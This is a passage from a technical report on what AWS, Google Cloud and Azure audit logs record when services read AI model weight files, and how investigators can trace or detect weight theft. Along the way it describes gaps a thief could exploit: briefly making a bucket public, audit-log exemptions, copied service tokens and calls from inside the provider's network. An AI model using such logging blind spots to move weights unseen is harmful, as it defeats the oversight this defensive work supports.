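4. CloudTrail writes a data event for the read and delivers it to the log bucket.

Going by AWS's descriptions of the fields, the data event should look roughly like this. Several fields are left out here, and the names and numbers are invented:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "principalId": "AROAEXAMPLEID:SageMaker",
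  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/weights-loader/SageMaker",
  "accountId": "111122223333",
  "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLEKEY",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": {
      "type": "Role",
      "arn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/weights-loader"
    },
    "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-11-03T02:13:41Z" }
  },
  "invokedBy": "sagemaker.amazonaws.com"
},
"eventTime": "2026-11-03T02:14:07Z",
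"eventName": "GetObject",
"sourceIPAddress": "sagemaker.amazonaws.com",
"requestParameters": {
  "bucketName": "weights-bucket",
  "key": "model-00217-of-00400"
},
"additionalEventData": { "bytesTransferredOut": 5000000000 }
```

The type `AssumedRole` means that the caller used temporary credentials from a role. `sessionContext` describes the caller's session, including which role issued the credentials and when. The word after the colon in `principalId` is the role session name, a label set by whoever assumes the role. AWS shows the label "SageMaker" for notebook sessions, but downloads for an endpoint may have a different one.

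The `invokedBy` field names the AWS service that made the request. AWS includes it for all four forms of service identity and leaves it out when the caller isn't an AWS service.

The source address is less informative when a service reads a file than when a person does. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, CloudTrail shows only a domain name for AWS services, and for events that AWS originates, the field usually contains "AWS Internal" and a number for AWS's own use. An investigator can't use either to find the machine that received the weights.

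These fields help detect stolen credentials. Suppose malicious code in the SageMaker container sends the role's credentials to a thief, who downloads the weights to a laptop. The entry would have the same role and session name as before, but it should have no `invokedBy` and an ordinary network address. It should also include `tlsDetails`, a description of the encrypted connection that CloudTrail omits when an AWS service makes the call on a customer's behalf. The developer's own software in the container can also use the role directly, so a missing `invokedBy` is suspicious only when the address is also unfamiliar.

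### Fields that can name a person

The example entry doesn't identify the engineer. CloudTrail has two fields that can, but whether they do depends on how the customer has set up its accounts.

The first is `sourceIdentity`. An administrator can require people to state who they are, for example with a staff username, when they take on a role. CloudTrail then includes that value in `sessionContext` for everything they do in the session, even if they use the role to take on another one. But in the SageMaker deployment, SageMaker takes on the execution role in a new session of its own, so the record of the read normally doesn't include the engineer's value.

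The second is `onBehalfOf`, which holds the ID of a user in IAM Identity Center, AWS's system for staff sign-ins. A feature called trusted identity propagation passes this user's identity from service to service. In August 2025 AWS extended it to SageMaker Studio, where engineers write code and start jobs. According to *Amazon SageMaker Studio now supports trusted identity propagation* (2025), administrators can now trace interactive and background sessions to the user who created them. The feature also lets training and processing jobs started from Studio notebooks use S3 Access Grants, which control access to files by user. *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026) tells administrators to look for `onBehalfOf` in the events of SageMaker and related services. A developer would still have to test whether the field appears when a deployed endpoint downloads its weights.

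Some outside companies that sell products for AWS can get temporary delegated access to a customer's account. When one of them uses that access to make a request, a third field, `invokedByDelegate`, gives the company's account number. The field doesn't cover AWS's own services or employees, so its absence doesn't rule out access by either.

### The field that names the source

`inScopeOf` comes closest to recording for whom a service was working. It can contain `sourceArn`, the resource behind a request from one service to another, and `sourceAccount`, the account that owns the resource. Two further parts describe the environment to which AWS issued credentials, such as a particular Lambda function. (Lambda runs short programs without the customer having to manage a server.)

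If CloudFront filled in this field, its value would differ between a read for the developer's distribution and a read for a stranger's. Anyone reading the log could then tell the two apart, as source conditions do at the time of access. AWS names Lambda and Amazon ECS, a service for running containers, as examples of services that fill in the field, but it gives no full list, so it is unclear how many do.

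The published examples are discouraging. AWS's sample entry for automatic maintenance of S3 Tables, a service for storing tabular data, has the type `AWSService` and the service's name but no `inScopeOf`. The entry records maintenance rather than a file read, so it is weak evidence about CloudFront. The excerpt Datadog Security Labs published in the AppSync case also contained nothing about the attacker's account. A developer can reliably find out what each service records only by running a harmless job through every service that can reach the bucket and checking the resulting entries.

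Investigators can also miss the field when the log contains it. AWS's guide to S3 audit logging defines a table for searching the log with Athena. The table has columns for `invokedBy` and `onBehalfOf`, but none for `inScopeOf` or `sourceIdentity`. The data is still in the log files, so investigators can search it by adding the two missing columns. The table in CloudTrail Lake, AWS's built-in store for searching events, already includes them.

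CloudTrail Lake has another option that might fill the gap. A customer can have it add an `eventContext` field with the condition keys that AWS evaluated when it authorized a request. If the bucket's policy has a source condition, these keys might include `aws:SourceArn`, the source that the service stated. This too needs testing before anyone relies on it. The field doesn't appear in the event history or in log files that a trail delivers.

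### The same file read in three ways

A read under a service principal leaves a much shorter identity record than SageMaker's. If CloudFront fetched the file, the entry would probably resemble AWS's maintenance example:

```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AWSService",
  "invokedBy": "cloudfront.amazonaws.com"
},
"sourceIPAddress": "cloudfront.amazonaws.com",
"userAgent": "cloudfront.amazonaws.com"
```

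There is no role, no session and no account number for the caller. The service's name appears three times, which adds nothing.

A forward access session leaves the fullest record. Athena is an odd tool for opening weights, but AWS documents how it reads from S3 with the caller's permissions. If an engineer called Dana uses a role named `researcher` to run a query that reads the file, the entry should look like this:

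```
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/researcher/dana",
  "accountId": "111122223333",
  "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "dana" },
  "invokedBy": "athena.amazonaws.com"
},
"sourceIPAddress": "athena.amazonaws.com"
```

AWS says the session's attributes are also passed on, so any source identity Dana gave should appear. Her network address should be in the earlier entry for her request to Athena.

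| | Service role (SageMaker) | Forward access session (Athena) | Service principal (CloudFront) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a record the customer can see? | Yes, with data events on | Yes, with data events on | Yes, with data events on |
| Which service made the read? | `invokedBy` | `invokedBy` | `invokedBy` |
| For which resource and account? | The entry gives the role and its account, but not the model or endpoint | The caller's account; an earlier entry should identify the query | Unknown, unless the service fills in `inScopeOf` |
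| Who started it? | Not in the entry, unless `onBehalfOf` is present; earlier events may help | The caller's role session, and a named person if the customer uses source identities | Unknown |

The account number in the first column is `accountId`, which AWS defines as the account that owns whatever granted the permission. For a service role, that is the account that owns the role. When the Datadog researchers made AppSync assume a role in someone else's account, a read through that role would have shown the victim's account number, even though AppSync was acting for someone in a different account.

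For CloudFront, the developer could compare the bucket's log with the log of visitors' requests to its own distribution. A bucket read with no matching request would suggest that the read came through somebody else's distribution. The two logs wouldn't match one to one, because CloudFront keeps copies of popular files and doesn't go back to the bucket for each visitor.

### Searches that skip the services

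AWS's ready-made Athena queries can miss these entries even when the log is complete. One query, meant to find access from other accounts, selects entries in which the caller's account number differs from the recipient's. AWS's sample service entry has no account number for the caller. The queries are written in SQL, where a comparison with a missing value never counts as true, so this query would skip such an entry.

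Another query looks for addresses with an unusual number of requests and leaves out every address that ends in `.amazonaws.com`. That would drop both SageMaker's reads and CloudFront's. This exclusion is sensible when searching for outside attackers, since nearly all reads by services are routine. For the weights bucket, a developer should run a second search for reads by services only and compare them with the jobs it knows about.

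### From the read back to the engineer

When a service role read the file, an investigator has to work backwards through the log to the `AssumeRole` event that issued the role's temporary credentials. The entry for the read contains the credentials' ID, `accessKeyId`, and the `AssumeRole` event normally contains the same ID, along with the role and the session name. AWS sometimes omits the ID from an entry for security reasons, and the investigator then has to rely on the role, the session name and the time of issue.

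The investigator next looks for the request that made SageMaker take on the role by searching for earlier CreateModel requests that named `weights-loader`. The matching entry shows the engineer's identity and network address. If only one request ever used this role, it is fairly clear which engineer's request led to the session, but if 30 engineers deploy models with it, only the timing connects the session to one of them.

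A unique session name would remove the guesswork, and AWS Lake Formation, a service that controls access to shared collections of data, provides one. When a job reads a table that Lake Formation protects, CloudTrail records a `GetDataAccess` event with a session name such as this:

```
AWSLF-00-GL-111122223333-B8JSAjo5QA
```

S3's entry for the read contains the same name. AWS's *Cross-account CloudTrail logging* (2026) explains that `00` is the format version and `GL` stands for a job in AWS Glue, a data-processing service. Next come the account that requested credentials and a random string. An investigator can use this name to match the two events, and the `GetDataAccess` event can also include the role or user that ran the job. Weight files don't usually belong to tables of this kind, but the design shows that AWS could make a service provide an exact link.

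When several SageMaker notebooks share a role, a customer can't tell from a CloudTrail event which one acted, according to AWS's *How can I tell which notebook instance performed which API actions*. They all use the session name "SageMaker". Studio Classic, an older version of SageMaker's workspace, has the same weakness. AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity* notes that the log identifies only the execution role, which is enough to identify a user if each has a separate role. If users share a role, an administrator can configure Studio Classic to record their source identities.

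Separate roles are the simplest remedy for endpoints too. If a developer creates one execution role for each deployment of its most valuable model, it can usually trace a role directly to the CreateModel request. Watching for unusual requests as they happen also helps. *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*, a detection rule from the search and security software company Elastic, flags people and programs using execution roles in SageMaker for the first time. It covers requests to create notebooks, training jobs, processing jobs, automated machine-learning jobs and pipelines. It doesn't cover CreateModel, so a developer worried about weights would have to add it.

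Even when a read can be clearly linked to a request, that request may explain little. An endpoint may add machines when traffic rises, or replace one that fails, and each new machine needs the weights. The read at 2:14 could therefore follow from a deployment an engineer made five months earlier, even if nobody made a request that night. By then the CreateModel event would have left the 90-day event history. In its instructions for a data-event trail, AWS tells customers to deselect management events to avoid paying for duplicates. This is fine if another trail keeps those events. Otherwise, the developer would still have a record of the read but would have lost the record of the request that led to it.

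The engineer named in the request may also not have sent it. If someone signed in with the engineer's stolen password, every entry in the chain is accurate but leads to the wrong person. CloudTrail logs successful and failed sign-ins, and these records may show an unfamiliar IP address. A newer field, `signInSessionArn`, identifies the sign-in session behind a request, so an investigator can separate the thief's actions from the engineer's on the same day.

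### When another account makes the request

Many companies keep important files in one account and run their services in another. Suppose the weights bucket belongs to account 111122223333, and a research team runs SageMaker in account 444455556666 with a role that the bucket's policy allows. If both accounts have turned on data events, CloudTrail delivers one record to the account that made the request and another to the bucket's owner, and each account pays for its own. The two records have the same `sharedEventID`, and `recipientAccountId` shows which account received each.

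An account with permission to use the bucket receives no log record of a request unless it owns the bucket or made the request. For example, an outside auditor with read access to the weights couldn't use its own log to see who else was reading them.

The bucket owner's CloudTrail entry for a file read can contain less than the requester's. In *Discrepancy Between CloudTrail and S3 Access Logs for GetObject Events*, a question on AWS's customer forum, a bucket owner had given a user in another account permission to read files. The owner's entry had the type `AWSAccount` and the other account's number, but not the user's ARN. AWS replied that the ARN is left out by design, to protect the other account's privacy, and that no setting changes this. It suggested having outside users first assume a role in the owner's account, so that the entry has the type `AssumedRole` and the session's full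 ARN.

If a developer owns both accounts, an easier solution is to create one trail for its whole organization, which collects the logs of all its accounts in a central bucket, and use `sharedEventID` to find the requester's fuller copy. This doesn't work when the requester's account belongs to someone else, because the developer can't see that account's log.

Failed attempts also appear in the bucket owner's log. AWS's *Receiving CloudTrail log files from multiple accounts* explains that when S3 refuses a request from another account, CloudTrail may remove the owner's account number from the caller's copy of the event, but the owner still receives the full event. The owner may therefore see a burst of refused requests from an unfamiliar account before any read succeeds. However, CloudTrail doesn't deliver entries for requests with invalid credentials.

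### S3 server access logs

S3 also has an older kind of log, the server access log, which records the requests that reach a bucket. Like data events, server access logs are off until the customer turns them on, and AWS delivers them on a best-effort basis. They arrive later than data events, "within a few hours" according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*.

| | CloudTrail data events | S3 server access logs |
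|---|---|---|
| Typical delivery | About 5 minutes | Within a few hours |
| Charge for logging, besides storage | $0.10 per 100,000 events | None if S3 delivers them to a bucket |
| Can cover only some files in a bucket | Yes | No |
| Size of the whole file | No | Yes |
| Time taken by the request | No | Yes |
| Requests with invalid credentials | No | Yes |
| Built-in check that nobody has altered the log | Yes | No |

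Logging the file size is useful for weights because programs often read only part of a file. If a request returns 64 MB of a 5 GB file, the access log records both numbers. Requests that return a few kilobytes from each of the 400 files would suggest that somebody read the headers to learn how the model is laid out. CloudTrail entries for `GetObject` may include the number of bytes sent, but an investigator has to look up the file's size elsewhere.

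Access logs can also identify the requester better when another account is involved. In the forum case, they contained the full ARN that was missing from CloudTrail. They also record the AWS region the request came from, if S3 can determine it, so a read from a region where the developer runs nothing would stand out.

They record much less about services. AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* lists fields such as the requester, the network address and the software that made the request, but none equivalent to `invokedBy`, `sourceIdentity` or `inScopeOf`. AWS recommends CloudTrail for logging what happens to files. A developer that keeps both logs can match the entries for a single read exactly, because S3 gives each request an ID that appears in both.

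### What it costs to log every read

AWS charges for every data event. If SageMaker makes one read request for each of the 400 files, CloudTrail records 400 events, which cost $0.0004.

Programs often download large files in pieces, several at a time, because this is faster. With pieces of 64 MB, a 5 GB file takes 79 requests (5,000 ÷ 64, rounded up). The model's 400 files take 400 × 79 = 31,600 requests. At $0.10 per 100,000 events, logging them costs about 3 cents.

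The cost grows with the number of machines:

| Reads of the full model | Events at one request per file | Cost | Events at 64 MB per request | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $0.0004 | 31,600 | $0.03 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | $0.40 | 31.6 million | $31.60 |
| 30,000 (1,000 servers, once a day for 30 days) | 12 million | $12 | 948 million | $948 |

A second trail that records the same events doubles the charge, and storing and searching the log costs extra. Even so, $948 a month is very little for a company that runs 1,000 servers, each with enough chips to hold a trillion-parameter model. For buckets that receive billions of small requests a day, AWS suggests not logging frequent requests of little interest, such as `HeadObject`, which returns information about a file without its contents.

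## What Google Cloud and Azure logs record when a service reads a file

Neither Google Cloud nor Azure logs file reads until the customer turns that logging on, so a developer that keeps the 400 files on either one starts with the same gap as on AWS. Google's log entries normally name an agent that belongs to one project, which makes it easy to spot a stranger's job but not a colleague's. Azure's can identify a single endpoint, but they show almost nothing about a caller that used an account key.

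### Turning on Google's Data Access logs

Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes four kinds of audit log:

| Log | What it records | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Admin Activity | Changes to settings, such as a new role or virtual machine | Always on |
| Data Access | Reads and writes of stored content, and reads of settings | Off, except for BigQuery |
| System Event | Changes to settings that Google's systems make by themselves | Always on |
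| Policy Denied | Requests that Google refuses because they break a security policy | On, though customers can choose not to keep the entries |

An administrator turns on Data Access logs for a project, a folder or a whole organization by adding a section to its allow policy. This one covers reads and writes of files in Cloud Storage:

```
"auditConfigs": [{
  "service": "storage.googleapis.com",
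  "auditLogConfigs": [
    { "logType": "DATA_READ" },
    { "logType": "DATA_WRITE" }
  ]
}]
```

According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, a project can't turn off a log that its organization has turned on, so an engineer who controls only the weights project can't disable that log. An administrator can also exempt chosen accounts from a log, and a project can't remove an exemption that its organization has made. Someone trying to cut costs might exempt a service agent because its reads are frequent and nearly always routine. The weights project would then seem to log every read, but the agent's reads would leave no entry. To rule this out, a developer has to check for `exemptedMembers` in the project's policy and at every level above it.

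An intruder who can edit the policy could add an exemption, or turn off almost all the Data Access logs set in that policy by leaving the `auditConfigs` section empty. The Admin Activity log should record the edit, so an alert on changes to this section is worth having.

Investigators also need the right role to see the entries, and Google Cloud recommends Private Logs Viewer. Neither Logs Viewer nor Editor covers Data Access logs in their default location. Someone with only those roles would find no reads of the weights and might conclude that there hadn't been any.

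By default, Google keeps Data Access entries for 30 days and Admin Activity entries for 400. Fireworks AI took about a month to establish that its intruder had reached weights, so 30 days is short. Customers can extend that period or send copies of the log elsewhere.

### Reads that leave no entry or no name

Cloud Storage doesn't log access to public files. An intruder with permission to change the bucket's policy could make the bucket public, download the model without signing in and then restore the old policy. The downloads wouldn't appear in the Data Access log, so the two policy changes in the Admin Activity log might be the only evidence.

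Some log entries don't identify the caller. Google Cloud states as a general rule that it doesn't redact the caller's email address when access succeeds, but its *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* lists an exception. When a signed-in person downloads a file in a browser but outside Google's console, the entry omits both their email address and their network address. An employee could take a weight file this way, and the log would show that someone had read it but not who.

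For such cases, Google suggests its Cloud Storage usage logs. Their standard fields include the network address and the number of bytes sent, but not the caller's account. The logs should go to a separate bucket from the weights, because writing them creates Data Access entries with no caller identity, which would clutter the weights' audit trail.

Log entries for failed reads can also omit the caller's identity. Sisodia (2019), in *principalEmail missing from PERMISSION_DENIED storage.objects.get logs*, asked on a Google forum why the log included the email addresses of people who opened files but not of those who were refused. Google currently may redact the caller's address when it refuses a read, unless the caller is a service account. The log should therefore include the address of a service agent that is refused access to the weights, but it may omit a person's.

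Finally, a download can look like a more innocent operation in Google's log. Mitiga's *Insufficient Forensic Visibility in GCP Storage*, an older advisory from a company that investigates cloud intrusions, warned that the log didn't separate different kinds of read, so theft could pass for everyday use. Google still puts file downloads and lookups of metadata, such as file size, in the same category, and both normally appear as `storage.objects.get`. A burst of 400 entries could be a theft of the whole model or a program checking file sizes. The byte counts in the usage logs would help to distinguish the two.

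Copies are easier to recognize. Copying a file produces one entry for the read and another for the write. Google Cloud says that for a copy made with its rewrite operation, the read entry includes the destination bucket. If a service copies the weights to a bucket the developer doesn't own, the developer's log should contain that bucket's name.

### One read by a Vertex AI agent

Suppose an engineer called Dana registers the model with Vertex AI, using an operation called `models.upload`, and the service's main agent reads the files. Going by Google's descriptions of the fields, the entry for one of them should look roughly like this. The project number and time are invented, and some fields are left out:

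```
"timestamp": "2026-11-03T02:14:07Z",
"protoPayload": {
  "serviceName": "storage.googleapis.com",
  "methodName": "storage.objects.get",
  "resourceName": "projects/_/buckets/weights-bucket/objects/model-00217-of-00400",
  "authenticationInfo": {
    "principalEmail": "service-123456789012@gcp-sa-aiplatform.iam.gserviceaccount.com"
  },
  "authorizationInfo": [
    { "permission": "storage.objects.get", "granted": true }
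  ],
  "requestMetadata": { "callerIp": "private" }
}
```

The `serviceName` field identifies the service that handled the request, here Cloud Storage, not the service that requested the file. The caller is in `principalEmail`, whose address identifies Vertex AI and the project. If a stranger's project had access, the entry would contain that project's number but would still appear in the developer's log, because Google writes Data Access entries to the project whose data the caller reads.

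The number doesn't identify Dana, the model or the job. Anyone who may register models in project 123456789012 could have caused the same entry.

The `callerIp` field doesn't help either. Google Cloud says it replaces the address with the word "private" when one of its services calls another over its internal network, including when a service agent makes a call that a user initiated.

### The other identity fields

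Google Cloud's *AuditLog*, the reference page for the format, defines several more fields that bear on who made a request:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `principalSubject` | The caller's identity in a form that also covers people and programs from outside Google |
| `serviceAccountKeyName` | The long-lived key behind the caller's credentials, if there was one |
| `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` | The accounts that obtained credentials for the calling account, in order |
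| `serviceDelegationHistory` | The person, services and jobs behind an action by a service's own account |
| `callerSuppliedUserAgent` | The caller's description of its own software, which Google doesn't verify |

The two delegation fields have similar names but cover different events. `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` records impersonation, in which one identity obtains a token for another and acts under the other's name. Mitiga shows an entry for an operation performed by a virtual machine's default service account. The delegation field names the Compute Engine service agent because it had obtained the credentials for the machine. A similar entry for a weight file would give an investigator two account names, neither belonging to a person.

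Programs outside Google Cloud can leave a more detailed audit trail. In another of Mitiga's examples, an automated job on GitHub, a site where programmers store and build code, impersonated a Google service account. The delegation field listed the code repository and the kind of event that started the job, so a read of the weights by such a job would be easier to trace than one by Vertex AI.

Whether the log names a person can also depend on which mode of a service that person chose. Document AI, a Google service that extracts information from documents, has an online mode and a batch mode. Traxler (2024), in *Transitive Access Abuse*, found that the service fetched files with the caller's identity in online mode but with its service agent's identity in batch mode. The log entry for an online job should therefore show the user's address in `principalEmail`, while the entry for a batch job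 shows the agent's, even when the same user started both.

### The history of a delegated action

Google Cloud acknowledges that "it can be hard to tell" from a service agent's log whom the agent was acting for. The `serviceDelegationHistory` field is meant to fix this. It can record the person who created the job, the agent that carried out the action, the service the agent belongs to and the job's ID.

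In Google's example, a user creates a job through the BigQuery Connection API, which links BigQuery to other data sources. The job needs a service agent to do something, and the agent's log entry includes these lines, shortened here:

```
"principalEmail": "bqcx-442188550395-jujw@gcp-sa-bigquery-condel...",
"serviceDelegationHistory": {
  "originalPrincipal": "user:my-user@example.com",
  "serviceMetadata": [{
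    "principalSubject": "serviceAccount:bqcx-442188550395-jujw@...",
    "serviceDomain": "bigquery.googleapis.com"
  }]
}
```

This is better for attribution than anything in the SageMaker entry, because the person's name is in the same record as the action. `serviceMetadata` is a list, so it can also describe a chain in which one service calls another. But Google's example contains no job ID, although the format has a place for one, `jobMetadata`, whose contents each service's team decides. If `my-user` had started 20 jobs that night, these lines alone wouldn't identify which one performed the action.

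Only some service agents supply the history. BigQuery's connection agents do, but Vertex AI's may not, and support could differ from one Vertex AI agent to another. A developer can check by registering a small test model, running a small training job and looking for the field in the log entries for the resulting reads.

### Matching a read to a deployment

Without that field, an investigator has to work from the time of the read. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* says the always-on Admin Activity log records Vertex AI operations including `models.upload`, `endpoints.deployModel`, `customJobs.create` for training jobs, and `models.export`, which copies a registered model out of the service. Each entry should include the address of the person or program that made the request.

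If Dana's `models.upload` entry is from 2:11 and the agent starts reading at 2:14, her request probably caused the read. But as with a shared role on AWS, only the timing connects the two entries. If other engineers registered models at about the same time, the investigator would need the file locations in their requests to tell which one caused the read.

Some reads may have no matching log entry. Google lists only one System Event for the platform, a record of machine verification, so the log apparently wouldn't show when Vertex AI restarted a failed machine or added one for extra traffic. Google also lists no operation that clearly corresponds to updating a deployed AI agent, the step that Shparaga and Hasson used to plant their code in Agent Engine. Google may still record such updates, so a developer who relies on the log to catch them should update a test agent and check whether an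 entry appears.

Separate identities make it easier to trace a read to the team or job behind it. If each team registers models in its own project, the project number in the service agent's email address identifies the team. If each training job runs under its own service account, `principalEmail` comes close to identifying the job.

Developers can also label reads by their own programs. Google Cloud lets a caller attach up to four pieces of custom information to a request, such as a job name or ticket number, and copies them into the log entry. A program that loads weights could send this with each request:

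```
x-goog-custom-audit-job: eval-run-5521
```

An unlabelled read would then stand out. But a label doesn't prove that a read is legitimate, because a thief who has seen the program's code can send one too. Signed links are stricter because the developer can include the label in the signature, so that changing it invalidates the link. Google's service agents won't add a developer's labels when they fetch files for the service.

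### The same read with a stolen token

In demonstrated attacks on Vertex AI, security researchers stole tokens belonging to the custom code agent, the Reasoning Engine agent and an account in one of Google's own projects. They did not steal any belonging to the main agent, which made the read at 2:14. According to Google Cloud, the custom code agent's address ends in `gcp-sa-aiplatform-cc.iam.gserviceaccount.com` and the Reasoning Engine agent's in `gcp-sa-aiplatform-re.iam.gserviceaccount.com`. If the developer uses the bucket only for deployments by the main agent, a successful read by either of these agents is suspicious whatever the other log fields contain.

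The comparison is harder if an agent has a legitimate reason to read the weights. Suppose the developer trains the model further on Vertex AI, so that the custom code agent loads all 400 files whenever a job starts. Malicious code in one of those jobs then copies the agent's token. Here is how its reads could differ from the normal ones:

| Field or clue | Normal training job | Stolen token on a laptop | Stolen token on a rented Google machine | Malicious code still inside the job |
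|---|---|---|---|---|
| `principalEmail` | The custom code agent | The same | The same | The same |
| File, operation and permission | `storage.objects.get` on a weight file | The same | The same | The same |
| `callerIp` | The job machine's external address, or a placeholder | Probably an ordinary internet address | Another external address, or the same placeholder | The same |
| `callerSuppliedUserAgent` | The loading program's | Whatever the thief sends | Whatever the thief sends | Whatever the code sends |
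| Time | Soon after the job starts | Any time before the token expires | Any time before the token expires | While the job runs |
| Matching `customJobs.create` entry | Yes | Perhaps none close in time | Perhaps none close in time | Yes, for the infected job |

Google Cloud records the placeholder "gce-internal-ip" instead of the caller's address when the caller is a virtual machine that has no external address and belongs to a different organization from the file. Google owns the machines that run customers' training code, so a normal job may well produce this value. A thief who rents a similar machine in their own Google Cloud account would produce it too. The logged address is therefore much more likely to expose a careless thief using a laptop than one who stays inside Google's network.

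The laptop's public address should appear in the log because the laptop is outside Google's internal network, but Google's wording leaves some doubt even in this case. Google uses the value "private" for calls from that network and gives service agents as an example. A developer could check this in a test project by copying a token out of their own training job and using it from a laptop.

The number of reads may help more in detecting theft. A normal job reads each of the 400 files when it starts. If malicious code copies the files through the same agent, the bucket's log should show a second set of reads. If the code instead takes the weights from the job's memory or local disk, the theft adds no Cloud Storage entry, because the only reads from the bucket were the job's legitimate ones.

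A perimeter makes theft with a copied token both harder and more visible. If VPC Service Controls blocks the laptop's request, it records the denial in the Policy Denied log, which is on by default. Google Cloud may replace part of the caller's address with dots in that log, but even a partial address deserves attention if it appears at an odd hour.

### Azure's storage logs

Azure's activity log, which is on by default, records changes to settings and keeps the entries for 90 days. It doesn't record reads of blobs, Azure's term for stored files. Storage resource logs can record those reads, but they are off until an administrator creates a diagnostic setting. The administrator chooses which requests to log (`StorageRead` covers reads) and where to send the entries, often a searchable store called a Log Analytics workspace.

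An Azure diagnostic setting records individual reads only if it is on the storage account's blob service. A setting on the account as a whole collects only measurements, such as the number of requests.

Suppose the developer runs the model on an Azure Machine Learning endpoint with its own managed identity. When the endpoint loads the file, the entry should contain something like this, with invented values and many fields left out:

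```
OperationName:       GetBlob
ObjectKey:           /weightsaccount/weights/model-00217-of-00400
AuthenticationType:  OAuth
AuthenticationHash:  8c1f...e2
RequesterObjectId:   5b0d...91
RequesterAppId:      c47a...3e
RequesterTenantId:   f200...7d
CallerIpAddress:     10.0.0.8:43122
```

`OAuth` means that the caller presented an access token from Entra ID. `RequesterObjectId` identifies the caller's entry in the directory, and `RequesterAppId` identifies the application. For a managed identity, both IDs refer to that identity. The developer can look it up to learn which endpoint read the file, unless several endpoints share the identity. Google's entry for a service agent doesn't identify the endpoint.

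Dana's name isn't in the log entry, because the endpoint reads the file under its own identity. The activity log should show who created or changed the deployment, if that happened within the past 90 days.

When an application acts for a signed-in person, the object ID identifies the person and the application ID identifies the application. The `RequesterUpn` field can also contain the person's username. If Dana opened the file through Azure's web portal, the entry could therefore identify both her and the portal.

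`AuthenticationHash` is a fingerprint of the token, so an investigator can group reads made with the same token even though the log doesn't contain the token itself. Azure's managed identity tokens can last for many hours, and machines usually reuse them. If a thief copies the endpoint's token to a laptop, the thief's reads should have the same object ID and fingerprint as the endpoint's normal reads, but a different `CallerIpAddress`. The same fingerprint at two unrelated addresses is good evidence that a token was copied. Reads by malicious code on the endpoint itself would match the normal reads in all three fields.

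### Sign-ins by Microsoft's own applications

An application needs a token to read a file this way, and Entra ID records token requests in separate sign-in logs for people, service principals and managed identities. Customers can use these logs to check when the endpoint's identity last requested a token, but a read can come hours after the latest sign-in because tokens can be cached.

The logs cover Microsoft's first-party applications less well. The ordinary service principal log has left out sign-ins where these applications obtain tokens without a user for Microsoft's internal work. Microsoft's reason is that customers shouldn't have to pay to store records of its internal tokens. It appears to have since added a separate log category for sign-ins by its own service principals. A developer that wants these records should turn the category on and check which services appear in it.

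If a first-party application reads a weight file with a token, the storage log should contain an entry with the application's ID. The ID is the same for every customer, so the developer can look it up to identify the service. The entry probably won't show which backup plan or scan the service was running. The developer would have to look for that in the service's own job history, if it has one, and match the times to the log entry.

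### Trusted services and account keys

The trusted services exception covers only network access, so reads that rely on it don't share a distinctive type of log entry. When a machine-learning workspace reads a file using its managed identity, the entry has the type `OAuth` and the workspace's IDs, whether the firewall is on or off. Services that carry out fixed operations, such as backups, may authenticate in other ways, so a developer should run one test job with each service it uses and keep the log entries for comparison.

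Requests made with an account key leave the weakest record of the caller. The authentication type is `AccountKey`, and the fields for the caller's object and application are empty because a key belongs to the storage account, not to a user or service. `AuthenticationHash` shows which of the account's two keys the caller used. The network address and the caller's description of its software may help identify the caller, but anyone with the key can send a false description.

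The activity log records requests to retrieve the keys, including who made them. That entry may be the last record that names a person. If an engineer retrieved a key and gave it to a service a year ago, the entry has expired, and any number of programs may have received the key since.

Turning off access by key is a better solution than reserving one key for a single service. A reserved key would separate that service's reads from everyone else's in the log, but Azure provides two keys so that customers can switch programs to one while replacing the other, and reserving a key gets in the way of that.

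The four attribution questions have these answers for the main kinds of caller:

| Caller | Is there a record the customer can see? | Which service made the read? | For which resource and account? | Who started it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google service agent | Yes, with Data Access logs on and no exemption | The agent's address | The agent's project, but not the model or job | In the entry only if the agent supplies `serviceDelegationHistory`; otherwise a guess from the time |
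| Customer's own service account on Google Cloud | Yes, on the same terms | Sometimes in `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` | The job, if only one job uses the account | The Admin Activity entry for that job |
| Azure managed identity | Yes, with `StorageRead` on | The service that owns the resource | The resource, if it doesn't share its identity | Perhaps in the activity log |
| Microsoft first-party application | Yes, with `StorageRead` on | The application's ID | The customer's tenant, but probably not the job | The person, if the application used that person's sign-in; otherwise unknown |
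| Holder of an Azure account key | Yes, with `StorageRead` on | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

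## Copies of weights in accounts the provider owns

A developer's audit logs cover the developer's own storage. Many managed services read the model files there only once, when the developer hands over the model. They copy the files into a provider-owned account (an account or project that belongs to the cloud provider and holds resources for a customer) and load the model from that copy afterward. Any record of these later reads is in the provider's logs, which customers generally can't see.

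Vertex AI and Bedrock copy the model files into accounts the provider owns. SageMaker instead downloads them from the developer's bucket under the developer's service role, so each machine that loads the model leaves entries in the developer's log.

### How Vertex AI copies a model

Google calls a provider-owned account a tenant project. According to Google Cloud's *Managing Tenant Projects*, it hosts a managed service's resources for a single customer but belongs to the organization that runs the service. For Vertex AI, that organization is Google. In their conference talk *The Good, The Bad, and The Vulnerable*, Balassiano and Shaty (2025) of Palo Alto Networks reported that Cloud Composer, Cloud SQL and BigQuery also use tenant projects. They had used a vulnerability to run code inside a Vertex AI tenant project, where they found customer data that customers could neither see nor control.

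Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference* explains how the files get from the developer's bucket to the machines that run the model. If Dana deploys the 400-file model with software of her own choosing, the process goes like this:

1. Dana sends a `models.upload` request. Its `artifactUri` field gives the address of the folder in `weights-bucket` that holds the files.
2. Vertex AI copies the folder to a different bucket, which Vertex AI manages.
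3. Dana deploys the model to an endpoint. Vertex AI starts her container on one of Google's machines and gives it the address of the copy in a variable called `AIP_STORAGE_URI`.
4. The container loads the files from that address when it starts.

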